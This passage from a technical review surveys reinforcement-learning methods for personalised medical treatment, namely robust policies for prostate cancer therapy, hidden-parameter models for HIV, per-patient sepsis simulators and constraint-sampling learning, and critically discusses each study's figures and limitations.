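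The gap of 0.05 is about a tenth of a point on the disability scale at each stage, which a patient would hardly notice. Compared with what doctors did, the pooled policy's estimated return was more than 3% lower in all three sources, while the robust policy's was 2% to 4% higher. A policy that averaged the sources' value estimates did slightly better than the robust one for the older patients but about 1% worse than the doctors for the younger ones. All these figures are estimates from records, and Xu and colleagues warn that the corrections they used to stabilise the estimates can introduce bias. They report similarly favourable worst-source results for a sepsis cohort with six sources. In the multiple sclerosis study, the test patients came from the same three sources as the training patients, so it did not test the policy on a new group.

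### Objectives between the two

Mandal (2026), in *Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data*, limits the adversary to changing the groups' shares:

maximise over π: the minimum, over all shares p within a distance ρ of the observed shares, of the sum of p_g × J(π, g)

This is average-case training when ρ = 0 and worst-case training over the known groups when ρ is large enough. In the example with treatments X and Y, X leads by 6.70 to 6.67 if the adversary can raise group B's share from 10% to 11%, but Y leads by 6.64 to 6.40 if it can raise the share to 12%. The method suits a clinic that expects a different mix of known patient groups. Mandal's analysis covers only single decisions and assumes that treatment effects within each group stay the same. A group missing from the records has a share of zero, which the adversary cannot raise under the distances Mandal uses.

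Chen and Marrero (2026), in *Boosted Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, try to improve outcomes for patients who do badly without worsening them for those who do well. They simulated treatment for high blood pressure in American adults aged 50 to 54, with a separate decision process for each patient, and grouped the patients by low, intermediate or high risk of heart attack and stroke. Their program learns the whole distribution of each patient's return, measured in quality-adjusted life years, rather than only its mean. In each group, the patient with the highest expected return serves as a reference. The program penalises the difference between the two least similar distributions in the group and, after each update, moves patients' distributions closer to the reference patient's.

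Adding these steps raised the worst-off patient's return in the high-risk group from 17.06 to 19.37 years, and the median patient's from 18.64 to 19.63. The reference patient's return stayed at 19.78. The other two groups showed the same pattern. Too strong a penalty made the results worse.

It is not obvious why this works. Each simulated patient's fixed physiology limits what any treatment can achieve, and making a patient's predicted future resemble a healthier person's cannot raise that limit. If the program without the penalty had already found the best treatment for everyone, adding the penalty could not have improved anyone's true return. A likely explanation is that 42 simulated courses per patient were too few to find the best treatments, and borrowing from similar patients made up for the lack of data. The penalty may also have raised some of the estimates more than the outcomes,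 because it acts on the learned distributions. Chen and Marrero acknowledge that errors in these estimates remain a practical problem when there are few trajectories.

### AT50 and the trial behind it

The prostate cancer study by Xie and colleagues compares average-case and worst-case training against AT50, the PSA-based rule for pausing and restarting abiraterone that doctors have already tried in patients.

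In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, the median time before the cancer progressed was 33.5 months for the 17 men on AT50 and 14.3 months for 16 men who took abiraterone continuously. The men on AT50 spent 46% of their time in the trial off the drug. Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues (2021) concede in *Response to Mistry* that the comparison group was not a randomised control, so some of the difference may come from who was in each group. Men could join the AT50 group only if abiraterone had already cut their PSA by at least half, so the result may not apply to men who respond less well. The cancer trials group ANZUP lists ANZadapt, a randomised trial of the same idea, as in follow-up.

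The simulator combines the equation for resistant cells given earlier with one for sensitive cells:

dS/dt = r_S × S × (1 − (S + R)/(κ(1 − λu)))

Here u is 1 on the drug and 0 off it, and λ = 0.95. The sensitive cells therefore stop growing at 500 cells on abiraterone, compared with 10,000 off it. In a tumour of 2,000 cells, the sensitive cells shrink by about 6% a day on the drug and grow by about 1.7% a day off it.

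The parameter values come from the PSA records of 32 men, 17 from the trial and 15 from the comparison group. Each man has his own starting numbers of sensitive and resistant cells, but all share the competition strength α = 6 and a factor β = 8 that scales both growth rates. The value of α is far from settled. *Integrating evolutionary dynamics into treatment of metastatic castrate-resistant prostate cancer* (Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues, 2017) was the first report on the trial. Its model had three kinds of cancer cell instead of two and, according to Xie and colleagues, assumed a competition value of about 2.

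### A policy with a memory

Xie and colleagues trained a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one visit to the next. At each monthly visit, the network receives the latest PSA relative to the pretreatment value, the previous decision, the time since treatment began, the share of months on the drug, the time since the last switch, and whether the rules require treatment now. The rules require treatment at the first visit and whenever PSA is at or above its pretreatment value. Xie and colleagues trained the average-case policy on patients with varied starting tumours but the same α and β.

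The simulator can run the same patient through two treatments, which no trial can do, and Xie and colleagues use this to define harm. A policy harms a patient if his cancer progresses more than three months earlier than it would have under continuous abiraterone. The *harm rate* is the share of patients harmed. Three months is roughly the interval between scans in the trial. Training did not penalise harm directly, and the harm rate does not count side effects.

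On 1,000 new simulated patients, the average-case policy kept the cancer from progressing for a mean of 50.35 months, against 29.58 for AT50 and 15.81 for continuous treatment. It harmed 0.2% of patients, compared with 28.4% for AT50. The gap in months may be an underestimate, because the simulation stops at 65 months, and by then 61.5% of patients on the average-case policy and 32.5% on AT50 had not progressed. Both policies used the drug in about 30% of months, but the average-case policy split this into a mean of 12.9 courses, against 6.2 for AT50.

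Those shorter courses explain much of the difference. For example, a patient resting from treatment might have had 2,000 tumour cells before treatment, nearly all of them sensitive, and now have a PSA at 80% of its pretreatment value. AT50 lets him rest for another month. In the model, the tumour then grows to about 125% of its original size, past the 120% that counts as progression. Tumours with few resistant cells regrow fastest during a rest, and AT50 did most of its harm in patients with such tumours. It harmed 39.9% of patients in the third with the lowest resistant share and 10.8% in the third with the highest.

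The size of the advantage therefore depends on the definition of progression. Xie and colleagues also tried a definition that counts progression only if the tumour is growing while the patient is on the drug. Under this definition, AT50 reached 52.60 months and the learned policy 53.79, the same as a rule that withholds the drug whenever allowed. They prefer the stricter definition because a tumour that has grown by 20% endangers the patient whether or not he is taking the drug. That is reasonable, but most of the 21-month gain then comes from restarting treatment before the tumour grows too large. AT50 with a lower restart threshold might achieve part of that gain, but the study does not include this comparison.

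The simulated AT50 also differs from the real one. The men in the trial were on abiraterone 54% of the time, while the simulated patients were on it for 29% of months. The two figures may not be averaged in the same way, but the simulated tumours seem to respond to the drug faster than the real ones did.

### Measurement errors and changing dynamics

PSA readings vary by nearly 20% for reasons unrelated to the tumour. When Xie and colleagues added random errors of up to about that size, the average-case policy fell to 32.96 months and its harm rate rose to 14.4%. AT50 fell to 16.46 months, hardly better than continuous treatment, and harmed 43.8% of patients. An error of this size can hide the 20% growth that counts as progression, so the rule that forces treatment may take effect too late. A policy trained with such errors reached 44.49 months and harmed 2.0% of patients.

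For changes in the tumour itself, they trained a robust policy against an adversary. They drew 32 pairs of multipliers for α and β, which gave α a range of roughly 2 to 18 and kept β much closer to its fitted value. The adversary is a second neural network that takes the PSA readings as input and is trained to choose the pair that will shorten the time to progression. A radius ρ, between 0 and 1, sets the probability that the simulator uses the adversary's choice in a given month. Otherwise, the simulator picks one of the 32 pairs at random. At ρ = 0.25, the adversary chooses the pair in about three months a year.

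The table gives the mean number of months without progression. The robust policy in it trained at ρ = 0.25.

| Test condition | Continuous treatment | AT50 | Average-case policy | Policy trained with PSA errors | Robust policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal model | 15.81 | 29.58 | 50.35 | 45.94 | 48.77 |
| PSA errors of about 20% | 15.81 | 16.46 | 32.96 | 44.49 | 38.65 |
| Random dynamics each month (ρ = 0) | 16.11 | 19.04 | 45.74 | 47.15 | 53.31 |
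| Adversary in a quarter of months (ρ = 0.25) | 15.68 | 17.92 | 39.12 | 40.91 | 46.57 |
| Adversary in every month (ρ = 1) | 12.72 | 11.65 | 17.46 | 18.80 | 23.26 |

The row with random dynamics involves no adversary, and its dynamics are slightly more favourable on average than the nominal ones because the multipliers for α average more than 1. Continuous treatment does a little better there and the robust policy improves by more than four months, but the average-case policy, which had learned to treat tumours with one particular α and β, gets worse. The average-case policy's harm rate rose from 0.2% in the nominal model to 8.9% with random dynamics and 29.1% against the full adversary, while the robust policy's never exceeded 1.7%.

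Xie and colleagues repeated the tests with 32 new pairs of multipliers from the same distribution. At ρ = 0.25, the robust policy kept its full lead (46.87 months against 39.30). At ρ = 1, its lead shrank from almost six months to about two (19.36 against 17.44), so part of its advantage against the strongest adversary was specific to the 32 pairs it had trained on. Its harm rate stayed low here too.

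### Is worst-case training too cautious?

Worst-case training can sacrifice ordinary patients to guard against unlikely cases, which is the usual complaint about it. Under treatment Y, for example, group A loses 3 of its 10 points. In the prostate study, the robust policy gave up 1.58 months in the nominal model, about 3%, but gained more than seven months whenever the dynamics varied at random or the adversary controlled a quarter of the months. Even a doctor who thought there was only a one-in-five chance that the nominal model was wrong in this way would expect slightly better results on average from the robust policy.

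Still, this was a mild form of worst-case training. Xie and colleagues trained with a radius of at most 0.5, which left at least half the months to chance, and they trained no policy against an adversary that controlled every month. The complaint might well hold for a policy trained that way. Training with PSA errors, another kind of protection, reduced the result with exact readings by 4.41 months, nearly three times the reduction from training against the adversary.

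It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from the adversary, because the study does not include a policy trained at ρ = 0, with the same random multipliers and no adversary. The closest is a policy trained at ρ = 0.1. With random dynamics, it did as well as the others, at 53.45 months. Against the full adversary, it reached 23.38 months, compared with 25.08 for the policy trained at ρ = 0.5. Most of the benefit may therefore come from training on varied tumours, with the adversary adding a month or two in the worst conditions.

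Training on varied patients was not enough to make a policy robust. Xie and colleagues trained policies on a wide synthetic population, with α between 2 and 8, β between 6 and 10, and resistant cells making up 0.1% to 50% of the tumour. Each patient's α and β stayed fixed unless the training included an adversary. They then tested the policies on the 32 fitted patients. In the nominal model, the average-case policy from the wide population did as well as the one from the original training population, 48.59 months against 48.43. But when an adversary controlled a quarter of the months, its result fell to 33.99 months, while the robust policies from the same wide population reached 43 to 45. Perhaps it had learned to infer a patient's parameters from his early response and rely on them, which fails if they change every month.

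The good result in the nominal model is encouraging for anyone who lacks data on the patients to be treated, and it agrees with a theorem in the same study about training on enough patients from a broad population. But although Xie and colleagues describe the wide population as built without reference to these 32 men, they chose its ranges for α and β to include the values fitted to those men. The robust policies from the wide population also still harmed 8.4% to 16.7% of the fitted patients against an adversary that controlled every month, compared with 47.3% for the average-case policy and 79.3% for AT50.

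Training and testing also use the same two equations in all of these experiments. The held-out dynamics are new values of α and β, and the 32 "fitted patients" are simulated tumours with starting points estimated from real men's PSA. None of the tests includes a tumour whose behaviour the equations cannot produce, such as one with a third kind of cell.

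## Inferring how a new patient responds, and adapting the policy

A recurrent network like the one Xie and colleagues trained can adjust to a patient's history, but it does not produce an estimate of the patient's hidden parameters. In an older line of research, a program first estimates these parameters to learn how a new patient responds to treatment, then applies a policy suited to such patients. This policy can be less cautious than a single policy for everyone, but the program can learn about a patient only by treating them.

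### The hidden-parameter model

*Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (Doshi-Velez and Konidaris, 2013) introduced the term *hidden-parameter Markov decision process* for a family of decision processes, one for each patient, that share the same rewards and differ only in the hidden parameters θ. The family has a *prior*, P_Θ, a probability distribution that describes how common each value of θ is among patients.

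The model assumes that a limited set of numbers captures every difference in how patients respond. It also assumes that these numbers stay fixed throughout treatment, and that the program can identify when one patient's treatment ends and another's begins. Finally, it assumes that each new patient's numbers come from the same prior as those of earlier patients.

These assumptions make learning much easier. If a doctor knew θ, she could ignore the patient's history, because θ and the present state would contain everything relevant to predicting the future. Because θ never changes, an observation from the first week is still good evidence in the sixth month. In a general partially observable problem, the hidden quantity can change between visits, so old evidence can become less useful. But real patients' parameters can change during treatment, and the parameters of patients at another hospital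 may follow a different prior.

### Learning the patient model from data

Doshi-Velez and Konidaris did not want to rely on known equations, so their method learns the dynamics from data. For each treatment and each measurement, it predicts the change over one step as a weighted sum:

change ≈ f₁(s) + w₂f₂(s) + w₃f₃(s) + …

All patients share the functions f. The first gives the average response in state s, and the others describe common departures from it. Each function is a *Gaussian process*, a flexible curve whose margin of error widens away from the data. Each patient has their own weights w, which stand in for θ.

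Suppose a drug changes the logarithm of the viral load by −0.5 on average in some state, and f₂ is −0.2 in that state. If the logarithm changes by −0.7 in a new patient, his w₂ is probably near 1. The program can then predict his response in states he has not reached, because f₂ is already known for those states. Each further observation updates the weights through a short formula, with no retraining.

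One test task was to balance a pole on a moving cart, using poles of different mass and length. With 50 observations of the current pole, the squared error in predicting its angular acceleration was a sixth of that of a model that pooled the data from all the poles. But the same policy works for every pole, so the task tests only prediction.

Learning the functions is harder than estimating the weights because it requires data on how each treatment changes each training patient at a common set of reference states. Killian and colleagues explain in their 2017 paper that every training case therefore had to go through the same combinations of state and action. That is feasible with a robot, which an engineer can move to any starting position, but a doctor cannot make a patient severely ill to complete a dataset. Without that overlap, the effects of patient and state are hard to separate. If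 one patient's records cover only severe infection and another's only mild infection, a weaker response in the first could be due to the patient or to the severity.

In 2016, Killian and colleagues called this a "critical flaw" and changed the model to

change ≈ f(s, a, w)

so that the hidden numbers are inputs, just like the state and the treatment. They can now alter the response in any way, instead of only scaling fixed patterns. The HIV simulator shows why this matters. The parameter b_E multiplies one term of the killer-cell equation, which a weighted sum can represent. But K_b, the level of infection at which immune stimulation reaches half its maximum, is in the denominator of a fraction along with the number of infected cells, and no short weighted sum reproduces that exactly. In their first HIV results, the new method matched policies trained on the patient's own data while using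 far less of it, and it beat a one-size-fits-all policy. Those results were representative examples, not averages over many patients.

Gaussian processes become slow as data accumulate. The 2017 version replaces them with a *Bayesian neural network*, whose weights are probability distributions instead of single numbers. Its repeated predictions differ, and their spread measures the model's uncertainty. On a small navigation task, training took just over 8 hours, compared with nearly 70 for the Gaussian process. For HIV, the network has 15 inputs: six for the patient's state, four that encode the treatment, and five hidden numbers. The hidden numbers are whatever helps the network tell patients apart, not physiological parameters, so a doctor could not read an infection rate from them.

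### The 2017 algorithm step by step

In the HIV experiment, Killian and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. They train the network on data from five simulated patients, with 500 courses of treatment each. A course is 200 decisions at five-day intervals, or 1,000 days.
2. When a new patient arrives, the program draws starting values for his five hidden numbers from the prior, sets up an untrained policy and treats him for one full course.
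3. It adjusts the hidden numbers until the network's predictions fit what happened, then adjusts the network itself, and alternates between small updates of each. With larger updates, the network starts to ignore either the hidden numbers or the patient's state.
4. It runs 500 imaginary courses on the fitted model and trains a policy on them, using estimates of Q(s, a).
5. It treats the patient with that policy. If the model's predictions prove inaccurate, it repeats steps 3 and 4 with the new data.

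They compared this with four alternatives. One learned a policy directly from the new patient, without a model of the patient's responses. Another built a model from the new patient's data alone, and a third used one average model for everybody. The fourth kept the hidden numbers but combined them in a weighted sum, as in 2013. After one course, the full method had found what Killian and colleagues describe as an optimal policy. The weighted sum came next, followed by the average model. One course of data was too little to build a useful model from scratch. All the methods learned good policies with enough courses, so the advantage of the full method is that it learns one faster.

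But speed is measured in courses of 1,000 days, and every course starts from the same unhealthy state. A real patient cannot return to that state after almost three years and start again. The training data are just as unrealistic, since 500 courses for each of five patients add up to more than 6,800 years of treatment. Hospital records contain one course per patient, usually with much less variety in treatment. Killian and colleagues are right that hospitals hold large amounts of past data, but these would include little data on each patient, and the HIV experiment does not test whether the method works on data like that.

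### Adapting within a single course

*Direct Policy Transfer via Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (Yao, Killian and colleagues, 2018) aimed to avoid training a new policy for each patient. As *Single Episode Policy Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zha and colleagues, 2019) describes the method, the program finds the best policy for each training patient in advance, then trains one network to imitate all of these policies, with the hidden numbers as an extra input. This *universal policy* can choose different treatments for two patients in the same state if their hidden numbers differ. For a new patient, the program only has to estimate those numbers during treatment, so it doesn't need to run the 500 imaginary courses.

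However, it needs a separate optimal policy for every training patient, and the imitating network may do badly in states that those policies never reached. Treatment also has to begin with placeholder values for the hidden numbers, and if the treatments chosen using those values do not reveal the patient's true response, the estimate may not improve.

Yang and colleagues handle this with a short test phase. A *probe policy* chooses the first few treatments, an *encoder* network uses the results to estimate the hidden numbers, and a universal policy chooses the remaining treatments. In the HIV simulator, the probe policy makes eight decisions over the first 40 of 1,000 days, and the encoder produces six numbers. All training takes place beforehand on simulated patients. The method does not need to observe rewards in the new patient, which helps when the reward depends on something that only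 a simulator can measure.

The probe learns together with the encoder. A third network, the decoder, uses the hidden numbers to reconstruct the sequence of states and treatments, and the probe earns more reward when the reconstruction is more accurate. Yang and colleagues also tried rewarding the probe for changing the patient's measurements as much as possible, but that did worse in the HIV simulator. The treatment that changes the measurements most is therefore not necessarily the most informative.

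Over 20 training runs with five test patients each, the method collected significantly more reward in the HIV simulator than any alternative. The 2017 algorithm failed to adapt within a single course, even though Yang and colleagues let it update its model every ten decisions. However, it was not designed to work within one course, and they ran it only three times. It took about 1,400 seconds of computing per patient, while the new method took 0.6 seconds. This difference hardly matters in HIV, where decisions are five days apart, but it could in intensive care. Reducing the exploratory period from 1,000 days to 40 is much more valuable.

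The same experiments give some idea of when estimating hidden parameters is worthwhile. In the navigation task, a hidden switch reverses the effect of each action. The method with a probe reached the goal in 20 steps on average, while policies that made no estimate took 49, close to the limit of 50. In another task, swinging up a two-link pendulum, varying the hidden masses and lengths changes the dynamics gradually. There the method took 100 steps, and a single policy trained on the worst tenth of cases took 91. Estimating the parameters should therefore help most when the same drug cures some patients and harms others. If patients differ only by degree, one robust policy may do as well.

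In one HIV comparison, a policy that received the true hidden parameters did no better than one that ignored them. This result is difficult to interpret, but Yang and colleagues suggest that training included too few examples of these parameters. That is plausible because all the training courses came from five patients.

### Later approaches

Newer methods still use hidden patient parameters but estimate them differently. *Ada-Diffuser* (2026) describes the hidden-parameter model as a special case of the contextual Markov decision process, in which some context determines the dynamics. It uses *amortised inference*, which means training a network in advance to turn observations into a probability distribution over the hidden values, so that the program does not have to refit them for each case.

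*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), which is about cooperation with unfamiliar partners, drops the assumption that the hidden parameter stays fixed. It gives the parameter its own transition probabilities, so the value can change partway through a task. A patient model built the same way could represent insulin sensitivity falling overnight or a tumour becoming resistant to treatment.

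Xie and colleagues don't use a separate estimate, and they train their policy on rewards from the whole course of treatment, including the first months. Training therefore favors an informative treatment only if the information raises the total reward by more than the treatment itself lowers it. A probe policy trained only to help an encoder is not penalized for the reward lost while probing.

They also prove a bound on how far such a policy, trained on N sampled patients, can fall short of the best possible one. The bound assumes that returns change gradually with the hidden parameters. If there are d hidden parameters, with d greater than 2, the bound shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−1/d). The prostate model has four, counting the starting numbers of both kinds of cell, so halving the bound takes about 2⁴ = 16 times as many patients. With the 20 parameters of the HIV model, it would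 take 2²⁰, or about a million, times as many. The bound is an upper limit on the shortfall, so a policy may learn much faster in practice. It applies only to new patients from the same population as the training patients.

Hidden traits also cause confounding when the training data come from hospital records. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (2025) simulates a nine-hour treatment in which the doctor can see how frail the patient is, but the record does not include it. The paper's correction brought the model's predictions closer to the true course of the illness without direct data on frailty.

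### Treating the patient before the policy fits

In the 2017 algorithm, an untrained policy chooses the treatments in the first course. Killian and colleagues list a starting exploration rate of 100%, which would make each of the 200 treatments a random pick from the four options. The patient would get both drugs about a quarter of the time and neither drug for another quarter. By contrast, the policy that Ernst and colleagues learned for the nominal patient gives drugs for about 380 days with some breaks. Random interruptions could also encourage resistant virus, which the simulator does not model. Yang and colleagues point out that for a hospital patient, one course is the entire stay. A patient in septic shock who received random treatment might not live to benefit from the improved policy.

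The estimation step does not require random treatment. A doctor could start with standard care, or with a policy trained for the worst case, and estimate the hidden parameters from the patient's response. But cautious treatment may not reveal the parameters that matter. Patients C and D, who differ only in how well the reverse transcriptase inhibitor works in their macrophages, look identical unless they take that drug. If standard care omits it, the estimate remains uncertain for a treatment that a new policy might introduce.

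A 40-day probe is much less risky than a 1,000-day one, but its reward does not include the patient's health. Yang and colleagues leave reducing the risk of probing to future work. They also acknowledge that the method works only if differences between patients show early. The difference between C and D might not show early, because the unhealthy state has so few macrophages.

Early estimation is also easier in the HIV simulator than in practice, because simulated patients all start from the same state and their counts drift from the first day. For example, a patient whose killer cells respond weakly might have b_E at 0.257 instead of 0.3. By the killer-cell equation, his killer-cell count would fall from 24 to about 12 per millilitre during 40 days without treatment, and the encoder could learn from that fall. Such a patient in practice would already have a count near 12, which would be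 informative only if the laboratory could measure such a small number accurately.

Assuming that patients belong to a few types can shorten the search for a good treatment. *Latent Preference Bandits* (2025) models treatment as a series of repeated choices, with no changing patient state, and argues that ordinary trial and error on one person usually takes too many attempts. If there are 20 treatments but only three types of patient, the doctor needs only enough evidence to identify the patient's type. Earlier methods required knowing the distribution of outcomes for each type. This method requires only that patients of the same type share a ranking of the treatments, so two patients can be the same type even if one benefits more from every treatment.

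### Patients unlike those in training

With five training patients, nearly every new patient falls outside the training range on some parameter. For any one parameter, the chance that a sixth draw falls outside the range of the first five is one in three. If all 20 parameters vary independently, a new HIV patient falls outside the training range on about seven of them on average, and has about a 3 in 10,000 chance of falling inside it on all 20. Discarding uncontrollable patients changes these figures somewhat. The 2017 method still worked on new patients, which is encouraging, but they came from the same prior as the training patients, so these results do not show how it would do in a population with, say, much weaker immune responses.

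A Bayesian neural network's uncertainty might at least show when its predictions are unreliable. Killian and colleagues tested this in the navigation task, where two classes of agent, red and blue, respond differently to the same command. They used the network to predict a red agent's movement in an area that only blue agents had explored. Its uncertainty was three times as large there as in areas that red agents had explored thoroughly. A model that pooled the two classes would have been too confident, because the blue agents' data would have counted as good evidence about the red agent.

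This property is useful, but both classes were in the training data, so the test shows only that the network can recognise an unfamiliar situation for a familiar kind of agent, not that it can recognise an unfamiliar kind of agent. If a patient is of an unfamiliar kind, the program still looks for the hidden numbers that fit him best, and a poor fit can look good if the first measurements happen to agree. The encoder of Yang and colleagues may be even less reliable for detecting such patients, because its training directly rewards a narrow spread in its estimates. Its confidence about an unusual patient could simply be a result of that reward.

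A more direct check compares each prediction with what happens next. Step 5 of the 2017 algorithm does this and refits the model if the errors are large. This can detect an unfamiliar patient even when the model's uncertainty estimate is low, but only after a treatment has produced an unexpected result. Refitting may also fail. In early trials without a large starting dataset, Killian and colleagues found that an overly flexible network could overfit its first few cases and then struggle to adapt to a very different one.

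### Simulators for individual sepsis patients

The patients in these HIV experiments all come from one set of equations. *MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) instead builds a separate simulator for each of 770 intensive care patients with sepsis, using records from the MIMIC-III hospital database. Each simulator tracks bilirubin, consciousness, urine output, two measures of blood oxygen, and lactate, a substance that builds up when tissues lack oxygen. The treatments are extra oxygen, intravenous fluid and a vasopressor.

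Each simulator combines simple equations with a neural network that corrects them. For lactate, the equation is

dLac/dt = k₇ × vasopressor + k₈ × oxygen shortage − k₉ × excess lactate − k₁₀ × fluid

Wang and colleagues fit a separate set of coefficients k and neural network weights to each patient's single record. Each set has about 50,000 adjustable numbers, and none are shared between patients. The fitting mainly matches the recorded changes in the patient's measurements, with further terms that favour smooth curves and agreement with the equations.

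A simulator can match its patient's record closely and still be wrong about other treatments. If the patient never received a vasopressor, the record contains no information about how he would respond to one. Wang and colleagues warn that more observational records would not solve this problem, because no record shows what would have happened to the same patient under another treatment.

The equations are also doubtful. Blood pressure, which vasopressors are meant to raise, is not among the six measurements. In the equations, a vasopressor only raises lactate and lowers urine output, while fluid only helps. The neural network may correct some of this, but a policy that learns to give plenty of fluid and no vasopressor could be exploiting the model.

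Wang and colleagues then compared three levels of personalisation. They trained an individual policy on the patient's own simulator, a cluster policy on a model of ten patients with similar dynamics, and a population policy on a model of 100 patients. Simulators belong to the same cluster if they make similar predictions for the same states and treatments. They held out 70 patients from the training of the cluster and population policies, then tested all three policies on each of these patients' own simulators.

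The main outcome is a modified SOFA score, which adds up the severity of failure in several organs, so lower is better. The table gives its mean and standard deviation across patients after 96 hours, and the share of time lactate stayed below a danger limit of 4 millimoles per litre. With fixed timing, the policy makes a decision every 4.8 hours. With adaptive timing, it also chooses how long to wait before the next decision.

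| Policy | Final score, fixed timing | Final score, adaptive timing | Time below lactate limit, fixed | Time below lactate limit, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 5.63 ± 1.76 | 5.87 ± 1.86 | 97% | 96% |
| Cluster | 6.61 ± 1.54 | 6.55 ± 1.67 | 91% | 88% |
| Population | 7.34 ± 1.87 | 7.28 ± 2.03 | 89% | 89% |

With fixed timing, the cluster policies closed about 43% of the gap between the population and individual policies. Scores varied widely across patients, but much of that variation probably reflects how ill each patient was, since all three policies treated the same people. The cluster policy scored lower (better) than the population policy in 71% of patients, and the other 29% did no better with it.

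Wang and colleagues trained each policy with only one random seed, so some of the differences could be due to chance in training. This matters most for the population result, which depends on just seven policies, one for each cohort of 110 patients. But they repeated the comparison with four other learning algorithms, and the final scores ranked in the same order every time, under both kinds of timing. The order is therefore probably real within these simulators, though any fault in the simulators would affect all five algorithms.

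Cluster policies did less well on safety. They kept lactate below the limit for longer than population policies in only four of ten comparisons, which covered five algorithms and two kinds of timing. Personalisation can also fail when a policy learns from a fixed dataset. With one such algorithm, the cluster policy had a worse mean score than the population policy (7.57 against 6.98).

In a second set of simulators, for dangerously low blood pressure, the population policy with fixed timing produced a mean pressure of 78 mmHg, within the target range of 65 to 80. But pressure was far too high in some patients and too low in others, so it was at or above 65 mmHg only 53% of the time. Cluster policies raised that share to 77%, about the same as individual policies.

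The individual policy is an ideal reference, because it uses a simulator fitted to the patient's whole record, including days that a doctor starting treatment would not yet have seen. The cluster result is also optimistic, because Wang and colleagues chose each test patient's cluster using the simulator built from that patient's full record, although they did not train the cluster policies on test patients' data. Of the three, a doctor could use only the population policy for a patient who has just arrived in intensive care. To use a cluster policy, the doctor would have to identify the right cluster from the first few hours of measurements, and Wang and colleagues leave open how to do that.

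## Starting from the policies of known groups

A hospital with good policies for several patient groups can try them on a new group and keep whichever does best, and it may not need to work out which known group the new one resembles. Mu and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm, Constraint Sampling Reinforcement Learning (CSRL), which also keeps learning in case none of the known policies is good enough.

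### Known policies as restrictions

CSRL turns known policies into *restrictions*, rules that list the allowed actions in every state. The HIV experiment derives two restrictions from the best policy for each of three known groups. The tight one allows only the treatment the policy ranks first, and the loose one also allows the treatment it ranks second. Including the option of no restriction, there are seven options.

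A separate learner works under each level of restriction. Under a tight restriction, the learner has no choice of treatment and treats new patients exactly as the known group's policy would. Under a loose restriction, it chooses between two of the four treatments. The unrestricted learner can choose any of the four.

For each 1,000-day course of treatment, the algorithm goes through three steps:

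1. It picks one learner to treat the patient for the whole course. This is a *bandit* problem, named after slot machines, in which someone chooses repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs. The algorithm picks the learner with the highest value of

   average return so far + c × √(log h / n)

   where h is the number of courses so far and n is how many of them this learner handled. Returns are scaled to run from 0 to 1, and c is 1.
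2. The chosen learner treats the patient. The other learners also train on any of its decisions that their own restrictions allow.
3. The algorithm drops the learner it has just used if three conditions hold. The learner's value estimates must have settled, meaning that the two sides of its equation for Q have differed by less than 0.05 in each of its last 20 courses. Another active learner must have a higher average return, and a less restricted learner must still be active.

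The last condition limits the damage from a mistake, because the less restricted learner can still find any policy the dropped one could have found. It also prevents the algorithm from ever dropping the unrestricted learner.

The second term in the formula is a bonus for learners with a short record. After 100 courses, a learner with an average of 0.5 from ten courses scores 1.18, and one with an average of 0.8 from 60 courses scores 1.08, so the learner with the lower average treats the next patient. This is sensible early on, because a low average over ten courses might be bad luck. But the bonus shrinks so slowly that if one learner had a steady return only 0.05 above the other six, the formula would still give those six more than half of the first 10,000 courses. Dropping learners is meant to prevent this.

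### The HIV experiment

Mu and colleagues tested CSRL on a new group of simulated HIV patients that might or might not resemble the three known ones. They compared it with unrestricted learning and with SSBAS, an earlier method that uses the same kind of bandit formula but never drops a learner. The table gives the number of courses each method needed to reach 90% and 97% of the highest return observed, averaged over 20 random seeds.

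| Method | Courses to reach 90% | Courses to reach 97% |
|---|---|---|
| CSRL | 288 | 940 |
| SSBAS | 7,875 | more than 15,000 |
| Unrestricted learning | 1,600 | 11,000 |
| Best single restriction, chosen with hindsight | 0 | 0 |

Mu and colleagues report that CSRL was 27 times as fast as SSBAS and 5.5 times as fast as unrestricted learning at the 90% level. At 97%, they report that it was more than 20 times as fast as SSBAS and 15.3 times as fast as unrestricted learning. The 15.3 doesn't quite match their table, which lists 11,000 for unrestricted learning and 940 for CSRL, a ratio of about 12. The 11,000 also has a margin of 9,700 either way. The advantage at 90% is much better established than the one at 97%.

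SSBAS had the same known policies, but it took almost five times as long as unrestricted learning to reach 90% because it was slow to stop trying the bad ones. In a second HIV test, where one restriction was far better than the others, SSBAS found it about as quickly as CSRL did.

### How imperfect restrictions can help

According to Mu and colleagues, every restriction was suboptimal for the new group, and the best policy was available only to the unrestricted learner. Yet the last row of the table has one restriction reaching 97% of the maximum before any learning. Both can be true if that restriction falls short of the best policy by 3% or less. Copying a known group's policy then gives new patients nearly the full benefit from the first course, but never the last few per cent. (The appendix attaches the remark about suboptimal restrictions to a separate HIV test, so it may not describe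 this one at all.)

Sharing data probably helps too. A learner that picks drugs at random will seldom produce the long, well-timed treatment that patients in this simulator need, but a policy from a similar group can do so on the first attempt. The unrestricted learner also trains on data from that treatment, so it can start from one that works and try to improve it.

Some of the speed-up may come from faster cuts to exploration rather than from the known groups' policies. The restricted learners cut their exploration rate by 1% after every training update, while the unrestricted learner cut its rate by 0.01%. At those rates, exploration falls to a tenth of its starting level after about 230 updates for the restricted learners and 23,000 for the unrestricted one. An unrestricted learner that cut exploration faster might have performed better, but the study does not include one.

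It also leaves out a much simpler method, in which a hospital tries each of the three known policies on ten patients and keeps the best. Since one restriction was nearly optimal from the start, this would have reached 97% in about 30 courses instead of 940, unless returns vary a lot within the group. CSRL's extra work is worthwhile when no known policy is that good, or when the last few per cent matter.

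The speed of learning also depends on which restrictions are chosen. In a simulation of algebra teaching, Mu and colleagues gave CSRL 13 restrictions on the order of problems. Cutting these to five sped up learning if the five included the best one and slowed it down if they did not. A hospital would have to choose its restrictions before treating anyone in the new group.

### The first patients in the new group

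CSRL learns from each 1,000-day course before it starts the next, so 288 courses would take nearly 800 years. A hospital could treat many patients at once, but more of them would get treatments that the algorithm had not yet learned to avoid.

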